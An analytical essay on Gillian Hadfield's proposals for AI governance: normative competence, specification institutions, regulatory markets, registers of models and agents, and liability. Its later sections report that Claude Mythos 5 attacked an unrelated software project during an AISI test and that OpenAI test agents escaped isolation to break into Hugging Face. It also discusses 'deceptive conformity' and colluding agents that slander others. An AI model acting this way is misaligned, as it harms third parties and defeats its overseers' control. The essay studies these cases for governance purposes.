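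Leibo and his co-authors expect people to go on disagreeing about values, so they want an AI system to fit the setting it works in, whose standards will also change. Designers who want to align AI with human values instead have to find one set of values, or some fair average of many.

Hadfield makes a similar criticism of the usual training methods, which fix a target in advance, though it is partly out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the constitution Anthropic published for its models in 2026 distinguishes rigid rules from judgment that can adapt to new situations, and argues that a constitution favouring judgment should in principle cope better with change. But to judge well about a community, a model still needs some way to find out what the community currently punishes.

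### Normative competence

Hadfield uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour drew them, and adjust future conduct. With the computer scientists Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, she has set out a research programme for building it into AI agents, which are systems that take general instructions, make a plan and act on it with little supervision. The three use "institution" in North's sense, and take the theory of how groups coordinate punishment from Hadfield's work with Weingast.

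Their main example is an agent that picks suppliers for a large retailer on price, quality and reliability. A local elected official sends a message urging the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The agent's instructions don't cover this, and written law may not settle it either. A competent agent would predict whether the community would consider it acceptable to comply, estimate how likely anyone is to punish compliance, and choose accordingly. Hadfield and her co-authors compare this reasoning to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", the imaginary fair-minded observer whom a moral person consults before acting.

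They define competence by comparison with an agent that already knows the rules and how people enforce them. An agent is competent to within ε if its total payoff, averaged over the communities it might face, is at most ε below the informed agent's. Suppose each community has three unfamiliar rules, the penalty for breaking one is 5 points, and an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it. If breaking the rules brings no gain, no newcomer can get ε below 15. Visible enforcement and institutions that answer questions would reduce this loss, and Hadfield and her co-authors suggest that dense rule sets, including silly rules, also help.

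They also want AI agents to punish rule-breakers, for example by refusing to deal with a firm that ignores court judgments. Otherwise, as machines replace human trading partners, people would lose one of their reasons to obey the law, which is a more serious form of the worry about self-driving cars. Punishing rule-breakers would also give machines considerable power over people. An agent that misread a rule would both break it and punish innocent people, as the young berry-eaters did.

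*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2026) tested whether language models have this competence. The researchers placed a small model, Gemma-3 4B, in a debate with two stronger models on difficult exam questions. The stronger models shared their reasoning only if the small model followed a secret norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise, they answered only "No response." The researchers made up 48 such norms so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering human etiquette.

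A memory of the last ten debates was not enough, even with Claude Sonnet, a frontier model. Results improved considerably when the researchers added a "normative module", a second model that edited the newcomer's message to fit the norm. But success varied a lot with the type of norm and the model used for the module.

In a harder test, the other debaters also had personal quirks that nobody enforced. For instance, if the norm was to include a smiley face, one debater might also write everything in lowercase. The newcomers copied the quirks along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the quirks most. Modules that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied them somewhat less.

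Copying everything can be sensible when it has no downside, so Wynn and colleagues added one by capping answers at 200 words and giving the other debaters habits such as opening with a sonnet. Children in comparable experiments drop pointless actions when copying them has a downside, but the models didn't. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model for the module, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

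Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models imitate behaviour without working out which parts of it a community enforces. The evidence is good for this setting, where the newcomer could have noticed that a debater without the quirk still got answers. It is weaker for ordinary workplaces, where people explain their rules and a model can ask about them. The debaters' unexplained silence is realistic for some online forums, but a new employee who got only "No response." would probably raise it with someone.

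### Model Specification Institutions

Even a competent agent can't predict a verdict that the community hasn't reached. People take such cases to a court or another classification institution. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want equivalents that machines can consult at the speed they act. Some could grow out of existing systems, such as the certificates that verify websites, the ratings on trading platforms, or registers of agents. For harder questions they propose a new body, the Model Specification Institution.

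They divide the work roughly as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| How to choose the institution's members | The community, through democratic procedures like those for judges and juries |
| What the general standards are | Citizens' assemblies, expert panels, digital juries and oversight boards, in a public specification document |
| How the standards apply to typical cases | The institution, through example data and reward models for training |
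| What to do in an unclear case | A human jury, or a prediction of its verdict that regular real cases keep accurate |
| Whether an agent must obey | The company that joins voluntarily, or the legislature if the matter is one for law |

AI developers would not select the members, which is the main difference from the public consultations that developers have run themselves. A retailers' association could set up an institution whose standards forbid agents to yield to political pressure, and each retailer could decide whether to join. A state-run institution could confirm for an agent whether a supplier has a court judgment against it, and state-licensed lawyers could give guidance on unclear legal questions.

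This part of the proposal is the closest to North's work because it addresses who writes the rules, but it is weaker on who keeps the rule-writers honest. A trade association might write standards that protect its members from new competitors, and this would be harder to spot if the standards were called a specification for AI agents. If nearly all verdicts come from a model that predicts what a jury would decide, people will mostly live under the model's verdicts, including its errors, and the few cases that go to real juries have to be well chosen to catch those errors. Two institutions might also give opposite answers, when Hadfield and Weingast's theory requires a single verdict for people to coordinate on. Some higher authority would have to decide which one governs, as constitutions do for churches and states.

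### When the norms are bad

A system that learns whatever a community punishes will also learn the community's prejudices. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that group enforcement can stabilize almost any rule. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) adds that the norms a system learns may be out of date. Some researchers have taught systems norms from children's stories, and stories from ten or twenty years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that people have since dropped. Robots trained on those stories could perpetuate those norms.

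Normative competence handles changes in norms over time fairly well, since a competent agent would notice that people no longer punish the old offence. It doesn't solve the problem of a cruel norm that people still enforce, and for that Hadfield and her co-authors rely on democracy. They define a democratic order as one whose classification institution reflects the equal worth of all and is ultimately controlled by its members, who can therefore change a bad norm without bringing down the whole order. Larger communities also limit smaller ones. US law, for example, lets a religious group shun members for immodest dress but doesn't let it abuse children. Hadfield and her co-authors also want agents to be able to tell a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake.

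These replies rely on the word "democratic" to supply the moral standard. The theory of coordinated punishment applies equally to a tyranny, and an agent that only predicts sanctions would serve one just as readily. Hadfield and her co-authors recognize this danger. They imagine a government pressing private employers to fire critics of its unlawful decrees, and they want employers to resist. But if most employers give in and punish those who don't, an agent that correctly predicts punishment will fire the critics. To refuse, it would need to give lawful institutions more weight than the behaviour around it, and someone would have to decide that in advance. Hadfield and her co-authors hint at this when they specify that agents should respond to "fair" punishment, because an agent can't learn which punishments are fair just by watching people punish.

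### Knowing without complying

A system may also correctly predict that a community will condemn an action and take it anyway. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by people unconnected to the test. No harm resulted. AISI then investigated how alignment failures had contributed to the incident (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

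Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report on this investigation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers. The model's reasoning also often treated the targets as simulated, on invalid grounds. This complicates the case a little, because a system that believes its targets are simulated has not exactly decided to hurt people. But a system that assumes this without good reason hasn't shown much respect for the rule against hurting them either.

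Two faults could explain the AISI finding. The weight on condemnation may be too low, as it could be for the robot and the vase, or the judgment the model gives when asked may not affect how it acts. A larger penalty in training would address the first fault but might do nothing for the second.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell accept that competence is not enough and define a separate property, normative compliance. They measure it by "sanction regret", which is how many more punishable acts an agent commits than one that follows the community's rules, whether or not anyone notices. Later acts count for less. Suppose two agents each make 100 deliveries and earn the same, but one breaks ten rules while nobody is looking. They may be equally competent, but the agent that broke the rules has a regret of about 10 and the other has none.

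The distinction is useful and fits the AISI case well. But to measure sanction regret, evaluators have to find the violations that the agent got away with. The measure also doesn't show designers how to train an agent that keeps rules when it would benefit from breaking them. Until designers can do that, better normative competence carries a risk. Wynn and colleagues warn that systems able to pick up unspoken conventions could also become better at "deceptive conformity", and an agent that predicts sanctions accurately can also predict when a violation will go unpunished.

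## 2019 to 2026: regulatory markets and legal infrastructure for AI agents

Developers may do a poor job of training AI systems to respect norms, or may not try. Hadfield therefore also works on the laws that would hold developers, and perhaps AI agents themselves, to account. In December 2019, she and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, applied the idea of regulatory markets from *Rules for a Flat World* to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. In a regulatory market, the government decides what regulation must achieve and licenses competing private regulators to achieve it. Hadfield and Clark give the fullest version of the proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2026).

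Hadfield and Clark see two gaps in existing AI regulation. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislators and officials know too little about AI, and work too slowly, to write good technical rules. China has written detailed rules quickly. One Chinese standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on one test list and at most 5 percent of those on another, but nobody knows how this requirement affects the quality and cost of the systems.

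Western governments mostly leave the details to industry bodies, which creates a democratic deficit because private engineers make choices about values. Most members of the technical committees at the International Organization for Standardization work for companies that will adopt the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the organization's fourteen AI standards and had to agree not to share them. One of the organization's documents handles discrimination with statistical measures, although regulators, judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination elsewhere in the economy.

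### How the market would work

In an article for the journal PNAS, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Hadfield uses the risk of bioweapons as an example. The scheme would run as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. An AI model must not make it easier for terrorists or other private actors to develop a bioweapon than existing non-AI tools already do.
2. Companies and nonprofits apply for licences as regulators. Each must show that its methods achieve the outcome, for instance through tests in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model.
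3. AI developers must buy the services of one licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch.
4. The regulator tests the developer's models, sets technical requirements and may collect fines. A developer in good standing with its regulator is in good standing with the government.
5. The government audits the regulators and suspends or withdraws the licence of any that fail to achieve the outcome. Their customers then have to find another regulator.

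Regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because every licence requires the same outcome. Hadfield and Clark hope that fees and private investment will fund new testing technology, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build.

A partial precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation of US securities brokers that writes rules for its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves the rules and oversees FINRA. But as Hadfield acknowledges, brokers can't switch to a rival regulator, and the commission doesn't judge FINRA by outcomes. *Liability for misuse of models*, a LessWrong post about a similar proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, offers a closer match, the London Stock Exchange's Alternative Investment Market. Each company on that market must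 hire one of several competing "nominated advisers", who checks that it meets the rules and reports breaches to the exchange.

### The lenient regulator

Developers who can choose their regulator have a reason to choose a lenient one. Hadfield replies that a lenient regulator gains customers only until the government notices, and then loses them all. Its competitors also have a reason to report it.

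This threat can keep a regulator strict even when the yearly chance of closure is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict regulator earns 10 a year and a lenient one 13, and both value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. The present value of the strict regulator's income is then 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If the government closes a lenient regulator with probability p each year, the present value of its income is 13/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)), which falls below 100 once p exceeds about 3.3 percent. As at the trade fairs, the main incentive is the future income that depends on staying in good standing.

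That is a modest demand on auditors, provided the government really will close a regulator. If only two regulators serve the market, closing one leaves half the developers without a regulator and gives the remaining regulator a monopoly. Hadfield and Clark would therefore make switching easy and perhaps cap each regulator's market share. Clark's company would be one of the customers, so the design of these safeguards should not be left to AI developers.

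Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han examined regulators' incentives in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually adopt more successful strategies. They warn against rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe companies. Companies will adapt to how closely regulators scrutinise them, which leaves regulators with little to catch and little reason to invest in better tests. The researchers recommend that governments reward regulators by default and withhold the reward from those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

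Hadfield judges that the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is "probably not higher and may well be lower" with private regulators than with public ones. She points out that campaign money, jobs in industry and a lack of expertise already make public officials vulnerable to capture. She argues from incentives, without data from a working regulatory market.

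All these replies depend on the government being able to recognise a failure. It can count self-driving car crashes, but it can't wait to count bioweapon attacks. Suppose a regulator gives a harmless task that stands in for weapons work to 200 people with an AI model and 200 without. Ten people succeed without the model (5 percent) and twelve succeed with it (6 percent). With groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of about 3.5 percentage points to a rise of about 5.5, so the model might make no difference or might double the success rate.

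Hadfield accepts that there is no established science of AI evaluation yet, and sees this as a reason to create an industry that would develop one. But officials need some of that science to decide who gets the first licences. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for frequent, countable harms, such as road accidents or fraudulent payments, than for rare catastrophes.

### Bills and audits

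A voluntary version of regulatory markets has reached state legislatures. Fathom, an organisation that Hadfield advises, backs bills to license "independent verification organizations". Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, explain the design in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. The government would define outcomes, and several licensed verifiers would compete to test whether developers meet them. A verifier could lose its licence if its plan proved misleading, its methods became obsolete or it lost its independence.

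A bill introduced in Ohio would give developers that submit to verification a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so a court hearing a lawsuit over harm caused by a verified developer's model would presume the developer had been careful unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Insurers might also charge verified developers less, and large customers might insist on verification.

Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, describes Hadfield and Clark's scheme as "opt-in". The term fits the Ohio bill, but Hadfield and Clark would make the purchase compulsory. A careless developer can ignore a voluntary scheme, and the legal protection it offers makes a lenient verifier more valuable to those who join.

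In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, identifies it as the first state law to require such audits. The requirement guarantees customers for private auditors, but a full regulatory market would also need government to set the outcomes and auditors to hold licences that can be revoked.

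### Registers of models and agents

Officials can't regulate models they don't know about. In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of frontier models, and her PNAS article develops the idea. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they used in training, where the data came from, how many parameters the model has, what tests they ran, and what they know about its capabilities and risks. A model would not have to pass any test to be registered, because the register is meant to help officials learn what needs regulating.

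Enforcement would rely on customers. Businesses would have to check that a model is registered before buying access to it, much as employers must check that a new hire may legally work, and would face penalties if they didn't. If officials suspended the registration, customers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" and suggests that software could check the register each time it calls a model.

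The switch works less well for models whose weights anyone can download. Hadfield wrote that such models were too small to count as frontier models, but the best of them are now only months behind the leading closed models. A company that runs one on its own computers has no supplier that can cut it off. She leaves open whether the duty to check should cover such internal use.

Hadfield wants a public register of AI agents. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, has proposed testing whether an agent can turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. Such an agent might sign supply contracts, hire people and set prices while its user was doing something else. An unpaid supplier would need to know whom to sue. Companies already register a legal address and someone to receive court papers, so a supplier can sue one without tracing its shareholders. Hadfield wants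 agents to have an equally durable and traceable identity, and those who deal with them to check it. Officials could then shut a misbehaving agent out of lawful business by revoking its registration.

### Who answers for an agent

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe two routes to accountability, one of which is a law requiring each agent to have a registered person or company that answers for everything it does. But courts rarely hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and a user who says "go make $1 million" may foresee very little of what the agent does. New liability rules would probably be necessary, and they would influence how developers build agents.

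Alternatively, legislators could make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, that can sue and be sued. It would then need assets that a court could seize. If an uninsured agent with $10,000 causes $1 million of damage, its victim recovers only 1 percent. Its owner could therefore take large risks while others bore most of the losses. Hadfield accepts that agents would need assets or insurance, and that the law might also regulate their relationship with users and developers, as it regulates company directors.

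The economist Shruti Rajagopalan raises a different problem with personhood in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law. An AI agent may act with no identifiable human in that position, and giving the agent legal status would not change that.

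Deborah DeMott, a leading scholar of agency law, rejects the comparison with human agents. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik 2026) reviews her view that agentic AI is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". In law, agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, in which the agent owes duties to the principal and can be liable for losses. Software isn't a person, however independently it operates. DeMott would still borrow the doctrine of apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably believe that someone is authorized to act for another. Mik doubts that this is necessary, because the user of a tool is liable anyway, and customers of an online shop don't usually think of its bot as separate from the company. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view when it treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website.

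This objection conflicts with Kolt's use of agency law in *Governing AI Agents*, but it does little to weaken Hadfield's first route. If the user of a tool is liable, a register is useful because it identifies the user. The objection is stronger against the idea of agents as legal persons, though Hadfield presents personhood as a choice for legislators, and Mik agrees that only they can grant it.

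Others want to divide responsibility more finely. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes separate rules for cases where the system drifts on its own, where a person uses it as a tool, and where the two plan together. Ordinary product law would still cover tools, while joint planning would fall under a control test like the one for independent contractors. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that software engineering can address several of agency law's concerns, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents.

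### Reputation among machines

Much trade relies on reputation rather than courts. Hadfield and Koh cite the 1990 trade-fair paper for an example of private institutions that keep records of past behaviour. They ask whether an AI agent that once broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever, since erasing old records sometimes improves cooperation. They also suggest licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance, like those people need for some occupations.

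Zhu, Lin and colleagues, including Hadfield, tested whether language-model agents can build reputations without a central record-keeper in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026). In their main game, one agent can give up c to provide another with a larger benefit b. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can't return the favour, but each giver becomes a recipient in the next round. If everyone refuses to help agents with a bad reputation, giving is worthwhile when γ, the weight on the next round, is at least c/b. For example, if c = 1 and b = 5, γ has to be at least 0.2.

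The researchers told each agent to pursue its own interest. In one condition, recipients could also broadcast a comment on how the giver had behaved, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. They tested eight models and ran each setting five times:

| Model | Gave without gossip | Gave with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
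| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The lower results varied a lot between runs, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points. Although the game was notionally endless, each agent had only four chances to give. When the game had a known end, reasoning models mostly refused to give, even with gossip. Standard game theory predicts this because nobody has a reason to give in the last round, which removes the reason to give in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

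Zhu and colleagues also added two colluding agents that gave nothing, praised each other and slandered the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders because the ordinary agents compared the gossip with their own experience. When the researchers replaced comments with a 1 or 0 and didn't say which meant good, cooperation fell sharply. This result fits Hadfield and Weingast's claim that people who punish together need a shared way of classifying acts.

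Real agents may be harder to discipline than traders in the trade-fair model, where a cheat loses every future deal. An operator who can give an agent a new identity for a small fee can escape that penalty. Agents might also delete or falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Pei in which cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records, but sometimes survives among shorter-lived ones. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) therefore proposes holding the people or organisations that operate agents accountable, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. This favours the first of Hadfield and Koh's two routes.

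### Agents that break in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in internal cybersecurity tests that were supposed to keep them isolated. According to Törnberg, the agents found an unauthorized channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up tasks. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find information about the tests. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* describes the incident as a breakout by two models, so it would look very different in a register of models than in a register of agents.

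Neither register would have stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face was not buying anything from the agents, so it had no reason to check their registration. An off-switch that works by deterring customers does not stop an intruder. The agents were also in an internal test, whereas Hadfield's model register covers developers that want to put a model on the market. A public identity might have helped Hugging Face find out whom to hold responsible, but OpenAI itself disclosed the incident.

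Knowing the company doesn't settle whether it is liable. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that US hacking law was written for people who mean to break in, but an AI agent may break in without any human intending it. Johnson (2026) finds in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may offer no clear answer. Klonick (2026) warns in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators toward the wrong remedies.

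Regulatory markets fit this case better than registration because they regulate the developer. A government could set a limit on break-ins during testing, and licensed regulators could inspect how developers isolate their agents. Break-ins are also easier to measure than bioweapons risk, at least when someone discovers them.

### Other designs for agent institutions

Törnberg takes from North the distinction between formal rules and informal norms, and points out that the OpenAI agents developed conventions nobody had planned. Törnberg's seven principles include authority that participants can challenge, independent judgment, and human control over collective goals. The most useful part of the proposal is a plan to give identical populations of agents different institutions and compare the results, which historians can't do with medieval Champagne. Törnberg has set up MoltJournal, a scientific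 journal for AI agents, as a first example. Operators earn credits when their agents review papers, and spend those credits to submit new ones.

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) draws on the sociologist Talcott Parsons rather than North, whose analysis of transaction costs offers no systematic list of the institutions a society needs. Ruan derives 64 functions from Parsons and checks them against OpenClaw, an ecosystem of independently run agents on the open internet. At most 19 percent of them are present there, mostly as technical infrastructure with little active governance. The checklist may help designers notice what they have left out, but the percentage depends on accepting that agents need everything on it, including "kinship and socialization", which Ruan also finds missing from five leading AI governance frameworks.
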